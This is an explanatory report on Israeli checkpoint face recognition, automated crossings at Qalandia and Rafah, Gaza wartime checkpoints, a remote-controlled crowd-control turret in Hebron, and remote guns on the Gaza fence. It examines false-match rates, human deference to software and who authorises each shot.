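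Street cameras have none of these advantages. NIST uses a separate benchmark to test searches for uncooperative people in video. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes this benchmark, whose results would be a better guide to Hebron's rooftop cameras than those of a mugshot test.

### How many red results would be false?

Even a low error rate can make most alarms false if the people the army is looking for rarely turn up. The real figures are secret, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose people make 2,000 crossings a day and the software gives the wrong identity in 0.2% of them, about twice NIST's round number. That makes four wrong identities a day. If 5% of records are flagged red, and a wrong match is equally likely to pick any record, the checkpoint gets 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 false reds a day, or one every five days.

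If one person in 100,000 passing through is wanted, and the software catches 98% of wanted people, there will be 2,000 × 0.00001 × 0.98, or about 0.02, true reds a day. That is roughly one every seven weeks, so about ten of every eleven reds are false. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Invented inputs | False reds a day | True reds a day | Share of reds that are false |
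|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.2 | 0.02 | 91% |
| Ten times as many crossings | 2 | 0.2 | 91% |
| Software catches only half of the wanted people | 0.2 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Wrong identities ten times rarer | 0.02 | 0.02 | about 50% |
| Flagged records ten times rarer | 0.02 | 0.02 | about 50% |
| Wanted people ten times more common | 0.2 | 0.2 | about 50% |
| No wanted person ever comes | 0.2 | 0 | 100% |

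The number of crossings has no effect on the share of reds that are false, and the catch rate has little. A tenfold change in any one of the other three inputs has as much effect as a tenfold change in another, but the number of wanted people who turn up matters most because it can fall to zero. If wanted men always avoid the checkpoint, as the soldier who worked there believed, every red is false, and better software can only reduce the number of false alarms.

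His testimony also suggests that some of the invented inputs are too high. The example produces about 0.22 reds a day, so a soldier who worked an eight-hour shift every day for three months would expect to see six or seven, but he said red never happened. The input most likely to be too high is the 5% of records flagged. If red meant "wanted for arrest", as he said, the army may have flagged far fewer people. With one record in 1,000 flagged, there would be one false red every 250 days, and true reds would outnumber false ones by about five to one.

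The 5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the figure of one in 100,000 people passing through, since both can be right only if flagged people almost never use the checkpoint. That is plausible for men in hiding, but Issa Amro says he is "red" and goes through anyway. If the army now flags activists who cross every day, most red results would identify the right person, and the dispute would be about whether he belongs on the list, which better face recognition can't settle.

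When the system gives a man the wrong identity and shows green, it raises no alarm. He goes through, and the soldier has no reason to ask for his card. In the example, this happens 3.8 times a day. If the system keeps a log, it will wrongly show that someone else was at the checkpoint.

### Can a soldier spot a wrong match?

The usual safeguard against false matches is to have a person check the results. Grother distinguishes systems that return a list of candidates for a human to review from "lights out" systems, whose top result counts as the answer. Red Wolf is closer to the second kind because it shows the soldier one face and a colour, though he can also see the actual person in front of him.

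People are worse at matching a face to a photograph than they tend to think. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp, Jenkins and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and did no better than students.

Choosing from a computer's list is harder still. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn, Schmid and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of similar faces that software had picked from a passport database. The participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Again, passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Such in-depth training can evidently help, though conscripts at a turnstile are unlikely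 to get it.

A computer's answer also influences what people think they see. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, had 376 volunteers rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label stating that a computer, or another person, had judged the two faces to be the same or different. The label shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale. It made them more likely to give the answer they had just been shown, but no worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. Labels attributed to a person had as much influence as those attributed to a computer.

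The volunteers in that experiment had nothing at stake, but a soldier has a reason to follow the system. If he overrides a red result and lets a wanted man through, he will have to explain himself to his commander, whereas if he holds the wrong man, the man detained bears the consequences. Police in the United States have followed bad matches even with more time to think than a soldier has at a turnstile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face.

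A soldier in Hebron can ask for a man's card and type in the number, which is a better check than his own eyes. If the software has confused two people, the number brings up the right record. But the soldier who described his orders for a red result did not mention checking the card first. Checking the card also doesn't help when the software has identified the right man but his record is wrong.

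### Do soldiers overrule it?

A Guardian interview published in April 2024 includes the claim that soldiers defer to the system. This is plausible given the experiments and Amro's statement that crossings stopped when the system had technical problems. But confirming it would require cases in which a soldier had reason to think the screen was wrong, and the testimonies contain very few.

The checkpoint soldier had no red result to overrule and no real yellow one either, though the soldier's description of yellow as a bug suggests they didn't trust the system blindly. The squad commanders who gave in when people refused to be photographed were deciding who goes into the database, which is different from doubting a result it returns.

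The lieutenant from the Civil Administration told Breaking the Silence about a case of deference that involved no software. The platoon commander who held a man at gunpoint at Gush Etzion Junction could hear him trying to explain himself but still waited for approval. So if soldiers defer to the app, it may be less because they trust face recognition than because armies ordinarily leave the decision to someone else.

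The closest case to an overruling is that of a man whom a unit released two hours after Blue Wolf showed red for him. The sergeant who told Breaking the Silence about it did not say who ordered the release or why. The app may have matched the wrong face, the record may have been out of date, or the army may only have wanted to question him. The sergeant described the app at that time as "very beta", so his unit had some reason to doubt it, but they still took the man in.

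## Do other automated gates need fewer soldiers on the spot?

If a soldier in Hebron always follows the colour on his screen, the army could connect the software to the turnstile and do without him. Crossings from the West Bank into Israel have worked roughly that way since late 2018. A Palestinian worker puts an electronic ID card on a sensor and looks into a camera, and panels open to let him through. This takes a few seconds, according to NPR's *Face Recognition Lets Palestinians Cross Israeli Checkposts Fast, But Raises Concerns* (August 2019).

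Israeli officials call the system "Speed Gate", and many of the workers like it too. Construction worker Imad Khalil told NPR that he used to spend a good two hours in a chaotic crowd and now passes immediately. The gates save workers time, but it is less clear how many fewer soldiers they need, because the defence official who praised the system talked about crossing times and gave no staffing figures.

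### Why a card makes the gate easier to automate

Palestinians who want a permit to enter Israel first go to an Israeli military office, which photographs and fingerprints them. The photograph goes into a biometric database and is linked to the person's card. At the crossing, the software only has to compare the face in front of the camera with that one photograph, a task called verification. By August 2019, about 450,000 of the West Bank's 2.7 million Palestinians had these cards, up from 383,000 in May.

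With a database that large, reading a card greatly reduces the risk of a false match. At the invented rate of one false match in 100,000 comparisons, a search of all 450,000 photographs would match about 99% of strangers to somebody, whereas a gate that reads a card makes only one comparison. The photographs are probably also better than those a patrol takes in the street, and workers have good reason to stand still and face the camera.

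Deciding who may pass is also simpler. The army decides when it grants the permit, so the gate only has to check for a valid card and a matching face. Nobody has to phone the liaison office, as soldiers in Hebron must for a yellow result, because a person without a card stays outside. The army can accept that because it treats entry to Israel as a benefit it grants, whereas people in Hebron may have to pass through a turnstile to get home.

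AnyVision, the Israeli company that developed the software, claimed a 99.9% identification rate in a presentation. This is a sales figure, and it is unclear what the company counted. If it means that the gates recognise 99.9% of rightful cardholders, they would wrongly refuse about eight of the roughly 8,000 people who used the Qalandia crossing near Jerusalem each day in 2019, and about 100 of the nearly 100,000 labourers who passed through all the crossings combined each day. One attendant could probably deal with eight refusals a day at Qalandia, but would have to be at the crossing to do so.

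### What the guards at these crossings still do

At Qalandia, workers go through a metal detector and a baggage scanner before they reach the card reader, according to Ynet's *Israel invests in high-tech upgrades at West Bank crossings*. A person still has to watch the scanner's screen, open suspicious bags and search anyone who sets off the detector. Officials told NPR that people who enter Israel for medical treatment, weddings or funerals don't go through the face check, so staff presumably check their papers by hand.

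Neither account describes what happens when the gate doesn't open for a worker. He would presumably need to ask a guard whether the camera had failed or the army had cancelled his permit. If the army had cancelled it, the guard probably couldn't help, since the liaison offices handle permits.

The gate therefore takes over the document check, which is a lot of work at a busy crossing, but guards still do the rest. If a guard needed 15 seconds to check each person's papers (an invented figure), checking 8,000 people a day would take 33 hours, or about four full shifts. In Hebron, the soldier who described Red Wolf also did the search and pressed the button. His shift would be easier without the document check, but the army would still need him at the turnstile.

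### Rafah: officers in a control room

In February 2026, Israel reopened the Rafah crossing between Gaza and Egypt to people on foot, after keeping it almost entirely shut for nearly two years. The plan was for about 150 people to leave Gaza and 50 to return each day. Egypt gives Israel a list of names the day before, according to Ynet's *Rebuilt but not manned* (2026). The Palestinian newspaper Al-Quds reports that the Shin Bet and the army then vet the names.

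Someone leaving Gaza meets no Israelis at the terminal. Palestinian staff linked to the Palestinian Authority run it, and a European Union mission supervises them. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, described the mission's job as monitoring the crossing and supporting Palestinian border guards, according to JNS's *Rafah Crossing opens to pedestrians amid Israeli caution* (2026). The Israeli army said its officers in a control room use face recognition to confirm that each traveller is on the approved list before operating the gate remotely (VINnews' *IDF Releases Footage of ‘Regavim’ Checkpoint as Rafah Crossing Set to Reopen* (2026)).

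Other accounts of the officers' role differ slightly. JNS's commentary *The problematic reopening of the Rafah border crossing* says Israeli operators can lock the electronic turnstiles remotely or halt passage. bne IntelliNews' *Israel reopens Rafah Crossing for civilian movement* likewise describes a remote system that lets Israel block unauthorised travellers. Unnamed sources told Al-Quds (2026) that Israel has a "control button" that both opens and closes the gates.

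These descriptions could fit two arrangements. If an Israeli officer has to approve every traveller, he is in the loop, and nobody can leave if the video link breaks. If he can only lock the gate, he is on the loop, and terminal staff could keep letting people through while he cannot see them. The army's own statement supports the first arrangement, which also fits the government's insistence on approving every name.

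Israel has handed the work at the gate to Palestinians and Europeans but kept the power to refuse people passage. A spokesperson for COGAT, the Israeli Defence Ministry unit that coordinates civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, said the "virtual" presence lets Israel stop people without the friction of permanently stationing soldiers there, JNS reported. The stated benefit is less friction, and the arrangement may not save much labour, because Israel still needs people to vet the lists and watch the cameras, and the EU has to send a mission.

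### Rafah: the second check for people coming back

People returning to Gaza go through the terminal and then a second check at Regavim, a checkpoint in territory the Israeli army controls. According to bne IntelliNews, buses take them there for face recognition and body searches. *'Regavim' drain* (Green, 2026) reports that Israeli security forces check their identities against the approved lists and strictly inspect their luggage. Only those who pass may continue into the part of Gaza that Hamas runs.

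Ynet mentions an Israeli inspection post, about 300 metres from the crossing, that monitors travellers "without a physical presence of soldiers". Al-Quds puts Regavim at the same distance, so the two may be the same place. If they are, the post almost certainly has staff when people return, because someone has to unpack their suitcases. Ynet's description would then apply only to the remote monitoring of the terminal.

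Israel thus screens people remotely on the way out and in person on the way in, probably because the risks differ. Someone leaving for Egypt is moving away from Israeli soldiers, and Israel's main concern is that a wanted man could escape. Someone returning could bring in weapons, money or equipment, which a face match cannot detect.

Israel and Egypt set the number of people who can cross each day, so a faster gate would not shorten the wait to leave. At five seconds each, 150 people could walk through a gate in under 13 minutes. Gaza's Health Ministry said that about 20,000 sick and wounded people were waiting to travel for treatment, Ynet reported. Even if patients took all 150 places every day and nobody accompanied them, it would take more than four months for all of them to leave.

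Israel closed the crossing again on 28 February 2026, during the war with Iran. COGAT later said it would partially reopen under the same mechanism, including the extra screening at Regavim, according to Daily Sabah's *Israel to partially reopen Gaza’s Rafah crossing closed during Iran war*.

### The wartime checkpoints inside Gaza

After Israel's ground invasion of Gaza began in October 2023, the army set up checkpoints with face recognition cameras on the main roads that Palestinians used to flee south. These people had not applied for a permit or put a card on a reader. The software compared their faces with photographs in military databases to identify them and flag suspected militants, the Guardian reported on 16 November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (2026). The databases include the photographs on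 the ID cards that Palestinians receive at 16, according to La Notizia's *Riconoscimento facciale a Gaza, la rivelazione del Guardian*.

The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the army uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon in early 2024. They came from a military department called Rolling Stone, which keeps records of the families, property, work permits and checkpoint crossings of people in Gaza and the West Bank. The department told Amazon that it intended to use Rekognition, the company's image analysis service, for face recognition.

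It is unclear whether Amazon's software ever matched a face at a checkpoint, although World Journal's summary of the investigation presents this as fact. The Guardian could not tell whether the 3.5 million photographs included any taken at checkpoints, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF uploaded millions of photos of Palestinians*. A small group of soldiers worked at Amazon's Tel Aviv offices to improve the face recognition system for Gaza, but nobody has established whether the army used the results, according to a Hungarian summary, 444's *Guardian* (2026). Amazon called its meetings with soldiers "routine customer engagement", and the army declined to comment.

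In a case that the New York Times reported in March 2024, soldiers acted on a match. On 19 November 2023, the poet Mosab Abu Toha was trying to leave Gaza with his family. He was holding his three-year-old son at a checkpoint on the central road when soldiers called him by name, La Notizia writes. The system had flagged him as wanted. Soldiers blindfolded him, and officers held him in a detention facility, where he was interrogated and beaten for two days.

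The match was wrong. According to La Notizia, soldiers later told him it was a mistake, while The Verge's *Israel quietly rolled out a mass facial recognition program* reports that they sent him back to Gaza without an explanation. The software in his case came from the Israeli company Corsight and from Google Photos, and Amazon had no known part in it.

Abu Toha's detention needed people at every step after the match: someone to call his name, soldiers to take him out of the crowd, guards and interrogators. UN bodies and human rights groups say that soldiers detained many other Palestinians at these checkpoints and held them without contact with the outside world. The cameras may even have made more work for soldiers, because a camera could pick out many more suspects than a soldier with a paper list could.

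### When staff can leave the gate

| Crossing | What the software compares the face with | Who or what lets people through | Who is on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebron checkpoint | Database of Palestinians | Soldier with a button | Soldiers |
| Qalandia, with a permit | The photograph linked to the card | Software | Staff for bags, searches and exceptions |
| Rafah, leaving Gaza | Approved list | Israeli officers in a control room | Palestinian staff and EU mission |
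| Regavim, returning to Gaza | Approved list | Israeli security forces | Israeli security forces |
| Wartime checkpoints in Gaza | Military databases | Soldiers | Soldiers |

Enrolment in advance matters most for the document check. It gives the software a good photograph and, where there is a card, a single record to check against. It also moves much of the work to an office, where staff can do it in daylight and without a crowd pressing on them. The army still employs them but no longer has to post them at the gate.

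A short list of permitted travellers can partly replace a card by keeping false matches rare. At one false match in 100,000 comparisons, a person who isn't on a list of 150 names has about a 0.15% chance of matching somebody on it. Against 3.5 million photographs, the same software would return about 35 false matches for each face. With a list of permitted people, the gate can also simply stay shut when a stranger arrives. A list of wanted people, like the one used in Gaza, is harder to automate because every match requires an arrest.

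A closed gate only keeps people out if it is part of a barrier and they believe someone will come if they climb over it. At Rafah, Israeli forces remained deployed along the Philadelphi Corridor, the strip along Gaza's border with Egypt. The army can take soldiers away from the turnstile because it keeps others close by. How many soldiers this saves depends on whether one group can cover several gates, and none of these accounts includes a figure for that.

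Checkpoint 56 already nearly meets all of these conditions for the people who live behind it. The army has registered the residents and photographed many of them, the turnstiles are locked by default, and soldiers are nearby. The army could already let a green result open the turnstile. But it also wants to search the people who cross, so it could remove the soldier only if it stopped the searches or did them somewhere else.

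## What does the remote-controlled turret in Hebron do by itself?

In September 2022, the army mounted a remote-controlled turret over Checkpoint 56 for use against crowds. It can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, which are blunt rounds meant to hurt without piercing the skin. The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes the system. According to the army and the company, a soldier chooses whom to shoot and presses the trigger, while software keeps the weapon aimed at that person and times the shot.

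The Israeli newspaper Haaretz first reported the system, and AURDIP, a French academics' group, republished the article as *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*. The army told Haaretz that it was examining remote control for "approved measures of crowd dispersal", which did not include live fire. The site it chose had a history of demonstrations and clashes. Issa Amro, a Hebron activist, saw no need for the weapon because fences, doors and gates already protected the checkpoint. He told Buxbaum, a journalist for MintPress News, that around 300 families used the checkpoint every day.

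That autumn the army also had two turrets on a guard tower above al-Aroub, a crowded refugee camp north of Hebron. *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes them. Most of what is known about the turrets in use comes from al-Aroub, because the army said on 7 October 2022 that the one in Hebron was "not being used operationally at this stage". That statement appears in the IDF's *New Remote-Controlled System for Non-Lethal Means* (2022), the army's fullest public description of the system.

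### What the turrets fire

Reports differ on the turret's ammunition. The army gave its longest list to Euronews (Min, 2022, *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets*).

| Who described it | Which turret | What it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Haaretz | Hebron | Can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge rounds |
| Army, after Haaretz published | Hebron, during the pilot | Sponge rounds only |
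| Army, in its October statement | The system in general | "Non-lethal means" such as sponge rounds, but no live fire |
| Army, as reported by Min | Al-Aroub | Only tear gas, stun grenades and sponge rounds |
| Witnesses in the Los Angeles Times | Al-Aroub | Tear gas or sponge rounds |

The sources disagree partly because they confuse what the weapon can fire with what the army allows it to fire. The army told Haaretz that the Hebron pilot would use only sponge rounds, and Buxbaum's article turned this into a claim that the weapon is "only capable" of firing them. Most likely, the system can fire all three munitions, and the army limited it to sponge rounds in Hebron while using tear gas at al-Aroub.

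The army has given conflicting answers about a remote-controlled weapon before. When it put a water cannon for foul-smelling "skunk" liquid on the separation wall in Bethlehem, its spokesperson said the device could also fire tear gas. The army then told B'Tselem that it could fire only water, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army installs new, remote-controlled weapon atop separation wall*.

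### Is it the weapon in the brochure?

Smart Shooter confirmed to The Register that its West Bank turrets are Smash Hopper systems, according to Vumetric's *Israel sets robotic target-tracking turrets in the West Bank* (2022). The Hopper is a light remote weapon station that the company launched in 2020. But Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* reports that the turret seen in Hebron was not on the company's website, which advertised two other turrets that carry assault rifles.

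Smart Shooter's brochure, *SMASH HOPPER*, also describes a mount for rifles with calibres from 5.56 to 7.62 mm. Soldiers usually fire sponge rounds and tear gas from 40 mm launchers, so the West Bank turrets are probably Hoppers with a different weapon attached. Lappin and Binnie (2022) describe a drone-mounted version of Smart Shooter's system that can carry a 40 mm grenade launcher. The brochure is good evidence of what this family of turrets can do, but it does not show which functions the army has switched on in Hebron.

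The army's promise not to use live fire depends on its orders and on which weapon soldiers attach. The brochure advertises "quick weapon installation", so soldiers could presumably fit a rifle to a standard Hopper without much work. The targeting software would work with either weapon, and the army already has remote guns at the Gaza fence that fire live ammunition.

### How the turret aims and fires

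The brochure sums up the cycle as "Lock / Track / Shoot". With the steps before and after the lock spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Scan. The mount turns its camera across the area. Smart Shooter offers automatic scanning, and the standard model's stated range for ground targets is 500 metres by day and 200 in low light. These are rifle distances, and a sponge round carries much less far.
2. Detect. Software picks out possible targets in the image. On Smart Shooter's rifle sights, which use the same kind of fire control, it draws a box around the target, as Wasserbly (2023) explains.
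3. Select and lock. The operator chooses a target and locks on to it. On the rifle sight this takes one switch. The software then follows the target as it moves.
4. Compute. The software works out where to point the weapon, allowing for distance, wind and speed.
5. Fire. The operator presses the trigger, but the weapon holds the round until it is lined up to hit. Defence Blog's *Israel buys more Smart Shooter’s AI-guided weapon station* (2026) describes the test as a calculated probability of a hit, which has to reach a threshold that the operator sets.

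The fourth step matters more for a sponge round than for a bullet. Suppose a sponge round flies at 80 metres a second towards a man 40 metres away who is walking across the line of fire at 1.5 metres a second (figures chosen for illustration). The man moves 75 cm in the half second before the round arrives, so the weapon has to aim that far ahead of him. With a rifle bullet travelling at 900 metres a second, it would have to aim only about 7 cm ahead.

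The turret cannot correct a round's path after firing. If a man being targeted stops walking just as the weapon fires, the round passes in front of him and may hit somebody else. Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, told Euronews that "none of the bystanders can be hit by the weapon". That claim is too strong for a slow round fired into a moving crowd, and it is false for tear gas, which spreads to everyone nearby.

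Mor also said that the system ensures the round goes only to the "legitimate target". The software can check that the weapon points at the person the soldier marked, but the soldier has already decided, rightly or wrongly, whether that person threw a stone or was standing next to someone who did.

### Could it fire without the soldier?

The brochure lists two ways of engaging a target, "Automatic & Manual", but defines neither. Automatic could mean that the software times the shot after the operator presses the trigger, as on the rifle sight. In that case, manual mode would fire at once, like an ordinary gun. Automatic could also mean that the turret goes through the whole cycle by itself.

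The first reading fits the other evidence better. The station comes with a remote trigger unit, and Lappin reports in *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station* that software and hardware safety features ensure that only the operator can fire it. Mor told the Associated Press that customers "always have a man in the loop". But these assurances all come from the company, and the army has not published the settings it uses.

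The army describes even less automation than the brochure does. Its October statement says that a trained soldier is in full control and marks a person using a sighting feature. The statement doesn't mention automatic scanning or detection, so it is unclear whether soldiers use them. The brochure also says that a Hopper can receive targets from other sensors. It may therefore be possible to link it to the face identification at the same checkpoint, but neither the army nor Smart Shooter has said that such a link exists.

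Some descriptions go well beyond this evidence. *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), a machine-written entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, describes the system as autonomously tracking and firing at targets. Tracking is automatic once a soldier has locked on to someone. Firing is autonomous only in the narrow sense that software picks the exact moment.

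### What people decide

If the army and the company are right about how soldiers use the turret, it is a human-in-the-loop weapon. The operator chooses the person to target, can lock on to a particular part of the body, and decides when to press the trigger. According to Mor, a human also always chooses the munition, though she did not say whether the operator can switch between tear gas and sponge rounds from his seat or has to load them beforehand.

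It is less clear what a commander has to approve. The army says the operator may mark a person "under circumstances where approved" in its standard procedures, and that it cleared the system for use in certain contexts "after receiving the required approvals". This could mean that an officer must authorise each shot, or only that an officer must permit the turret's use during a particular clash. The difference matters in practice because an operator with general permission can go from watching to shooting in seconds.

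The army says that the turret improves commanders' supervision of soldiers. This is plausible, because an officer could watch the same video as the operator, but would find it hard to see what a soldier aiming a launcher in the street sees. The video would also help investigators examine a disputed shot, if the army kept it and let them see it.

Accounts differ on where the operator sits. Israel National News, a right-wing Israeli outlet, reported that soldiers controlled the Hebron turret from off-site. At al-Aroub, the Associated Press found the operators inside a guard tower. The turret there protects its operator, but he still has to be at the camp and can't serve elsewhere. The army has not claimed that one operator can run several turrets.

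### What residents of al-Aroub describe

Residents told the Associated Press that the turrets fire without warning. Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student who lives below the tower, said the weapon is "even faster than the soldiers" and that its tear gas reaches the far end of the camp. He told Euronews that when a soldier sees a little boy, "he presses a button or something and it fires by ...". This fits how the cycle above would look from the street, with a soldier pressing something and the machine aiming, although it also sounds like an autonomous weapon.

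Firing without warning doesn't show that the turret acts alone, since a soldier with a launcher can do the same. Residents can run for cover when they see a soldier raise his weapon, but a turret on a tower doesn't give them that cue because it is always pointing somewhere. Amro said that every time he walked through the Hebron checkpoint, he was afraid the weapon was pointing at him, or at women and children.

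Other witnesses said the turrets fired when young men poured into the streets and threw stones and firebombs at soldiers. Much of the gas reached people who had not taken part. Shopkeeper Hussein al-Muzyeen said residents had learned not to open doors or windows.

Abu Hishesh also described almost nightly clashes in which soldiers stormed the camp while the turret fired tear gas up and down the hill. So the turret supported soldiers on the ground, who still had to enter the camp to make searches or arrests.

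### Safer for whom?

The army and Smart Shooter mainly claim that the turret keeps soldiers out of danger and makes shots more accurate. The remote mount protects the operator, while the fire control system improves the aim, and soldiers can have better aim without a turret. Who Profits, a research group that investigates companies involved in the occupation, says the army began issuing Smart Shooter's sights to infantry brigades in 2018. Wanting fewer stray shots is therefore a reason to buy the sight, but not in itself a reason to move the soldier away from the weapon.

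Remote control protects the turret's operator, but the soldiers who search people and staff the turnstiles are as exposed as before. The two soldiers whom gunmen killed outside Hebron in October 2026 had been checking cars at a temporary checkpoint, according to The Times of Israel's *2 soldiers killed in West Bank shooting* (2026). A fixed turret with sponge rounds would have done little against the gunmen, who used buildings as cover and fought for more than 20 minutes before officers outflanked them in a side street.

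Accuracy matters most for sponge rounds, because the injury depends heavily on where they hit. Palestinians have lost eyes to them, and Dror Sadot, a B'Tselem spokeswoman, told the Associated Press that they can kill. The army says the turret lets soldiers aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body. If operators do that, a steadier weapon should cause fewer serious injuries. But the same precision would help an operator who wanted to hit someone in the face, so the benefit depends on his orders and on whether anyone checks that he follows them.

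Critics worry that the turret will make soldiers more willing to shoot. Omar Shakir of Human Rights Watch told Euronews that such technology removes some of the human judgement that policing requires. Human Rights Watch's *Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) warns that autonomous weapons could help automate uses of force that are already frequently unlawful. That warning applies more to future weapons than to this turret, since a soldier still orders every shot. But remote control alone may make soldiers more willing to fire, because an operator behind a wall runs no risk by firing and sees the people below as figures on a screen.

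Distance could also reduce violence. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that automated systems could do so because they aim better and have no emotions. A soldier out of range of stones also has less reason to panic. Both effects are plausible, and neither side has offered counts of rounds fired or people injured before and after the army installed the turrets. The accounts from al-Aroub suggest heavy use of tear gas, but they don't include how much soldiers fired by hand before.

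Scharre's larger worry was that, without international rules, someone will eventually equip such systems to use deadly force. The Hopper would need no new technology for this, because Smart Shooter already sells it as a rifle mount.

Amro said Hebron residents also feared that someone could misuse or hack the weapon without being held accountable. Hacking is possible in principle, since a Hopper can connect to a command system by cable or wirelessly. A cable to a nearby tower would be much harder to attack than a radio link, but it is unclear which the army uses. Amro cited no case of hacking. Misuse seems more likely, because it requires only an authorised soldier who fires when he shouldn't.

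Amro also objected that Israel tests weapons on Palestinians and then sells them abroad. The army called the Hebron installation a pilot, and Smart Shooter uses its record in Israel to win customers. In *Smart Shooter to supply drone-intercept systems*, an Israel National News report on a May 2026 contract, Mor calls the operational experience gained in Israel "a significant growth engine for us internationally". She was talking about the company's products in general, which soldiers have also used in war, so her remark doesn't show that the West Bank turrets helped sales.

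### What happened after the pilot

At first, the turrets spread beyond Hebron. Haaretz reported in September 2022 that Hebron had the only one in the West Bank. Within weeks Al-Aroub had two, and by June 2023 Human Rights Watch listed one in Bethlehem as well. Who Profits places the Bethlehem turret on a military watchtower overlooking Aida refugee camp.

A 2024 photograph in Global Voices' *Israel is using surveillance technology to subjugate and target Palestinians* (2024) shows the Hebron turret still in place over the Shuhada Street checkpoint. The photograph can't show whether the weapon was loaded or whether soldiers had ever fired it at anyone. It is unclear whether the army ended the pilot, made the turret a permanent part of the checkpoint or simply left it there.

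The army has kept buying the Hopper. The May 2026 contract is worth up to 14.6 million shekels (about $5 million), and Smart Shooter announced another in June for up to 7.4 million. According to Defence Blog, the company says the army has used Hoppers for several years. The reports on both purchases emphasise shooting down small drones, which is a different job from crowd control. All Israel News' *IDF expands deployment of AI-powered SMASH Hopper defense systems* says the army will mount the weapon on dozens more platforms "across the country" and singles out the north, where Hezbollah has flown explosive drones at Israeli troops. None of these reports mentions Hebron or al-Aroub.

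## Who decides to fire the remote guns on the Gaza fence?

Since 2008 the Israeli army has had remote guns along the fence around Gaza. They fire live ammunition, which the army says its Hebron turret does not do. A soldier watching a screen identifies the target, the battalion commander or his deputy decides whether to shoot, and an operator with a joystick, usually several kilometres from the gun, presses the button. Rafael, a state-owned Israeli company, makes the system and sells it as Sentry Tech. The army calls it Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "Sees-Fires".

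### The towers and the control rooms

Each gun sits in an unmanned armoured tower about 4.5 metres tall and just under two metres across, according to StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010). Haaretz's *Lethal joysticks* (2010) describes a metal dome that opens at the press of a button to reveal a heavy machine gun with a camera beside it. The gun fires half-inch bullets, though Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives the calibre as 7.62 mm. The half-inch gun can typically hit people 1 to 1.5 km away, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza*.

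Haaretz reports a tower every few kilometres, while Cook, in *Israel's Video Game Killing Technology*, reports one every few hundred metres. Haaretz's spacing is more consistent with the guns' range. A gun that reaches 1.5 km in each direction covers up to 3 km of fence, so 20 towers could in principle cover the 60 km border, whereas placing one every 500 metres would require 120.

The lookouts work in operations rooms at the battalion headquarters. Haaretz's *IDF's newest heroes* (2010) describes the one at Kissufim, where six soldiers aged 18 and 19 watched black-and-white screens and switched to radar in fog. The gun operator sat on a raised platform in the middle. All four battalion command centres along the border had similar rooms. In one observation room, each soldier had three screens with five views on each, Michigan Public reported in 2016. At Nahal Oz, a base facing Gaza City,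 lookouts divided 40 square kilometres of Gaza into ten sectors and scanned them in four-hour stretches, according to the Jewish news agency JTA.

All the lookouts and operators are women. The army told Haaretz that it chose women because of "manpower considerations". Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, told Cook that combat units were short of male recruits, and that women could do this job without breaking a social taboo against risking women's lives. The guns therefore let the army use soldiers it would not have sent to patrol the fence.

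### From a sighting to a shot

*Lethal joysticks*, for which Haaretz interviewed officers and trainees, has the fullest account of how the army authorises a shot.

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Notice someone near the fence | Sensors or a lookout |
| Judge whether the person is a threat | Lookout, then her shift commander |
| Choose the response | Battalion commander or his deputy |
| Release the two safety catches | An officer in the next room releases one of them |
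| Aim and fire | Operator |

The lookout judges whether people are civilians or militants from the way they walk and what they carry, without needing to know their names. The army calls this step "incriminating". Her shift commander then checks the screen. If the shift commander agrees that something is wrong, she reports it to the battalion's operations room, where the battalion commander often comes to look for himself.

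The commander can order the operator to open the dome, fire near the person as a warning, or shoot the person. Opening the dome is often enough to make people leave. A lookout trained to use the gun takes the seat on the platform only after an order. When a sensor has located the target, the gun can turn towards it by itself, and the operator then tracks the target on her screen.

The battalion commander decides whether to fire, but he depends heavily on the lookout. Major Uri Avital of the Field Intelligence Corps called her "the professional, the authority" on whether a person is holding a weapon. The commander can see the same picture, but he has not spent months watching the field and the people who farm it, so he may not be able to tell if she mistakes a tool for a rifle.

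Avital said that operators need at least a year's experience in the Gaza area. The gun course takes another week, including a two-day psychological workshop. Colonel Tal Braun, the head of the Field Intelligence School, said that no graduate had ever failed to shoot when the task required it.

The whole procedure takes less than two minutes, according to Haaretz. In two minutes a person can walk about 170 metres at 1.4 metres a second, or run 480 metres at 4 metres a second. The army's no-go zone inside Gaza was up to 300 metres deep in 2010, so the procedure was quick enough to stop somebody walking towards the fence but could be too slow to stop a runner.

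### How many people the guns have shot

The army has refused to say how many people the guns have shot. In July 2010, two years after the system came into use, Haaretz reported that the number was apparently "several dozens". Its March 2010 article said that dozens of militants had been hit after lookouts identified them, but that could include people shot by infantry or aircraft, so the two figures may count different things. Cook reports that the army did admit the guns had killed at least two Palestinians several hundred metres inside Gaza in December 2009. It is unclear how many people the guns have shot since 2010.

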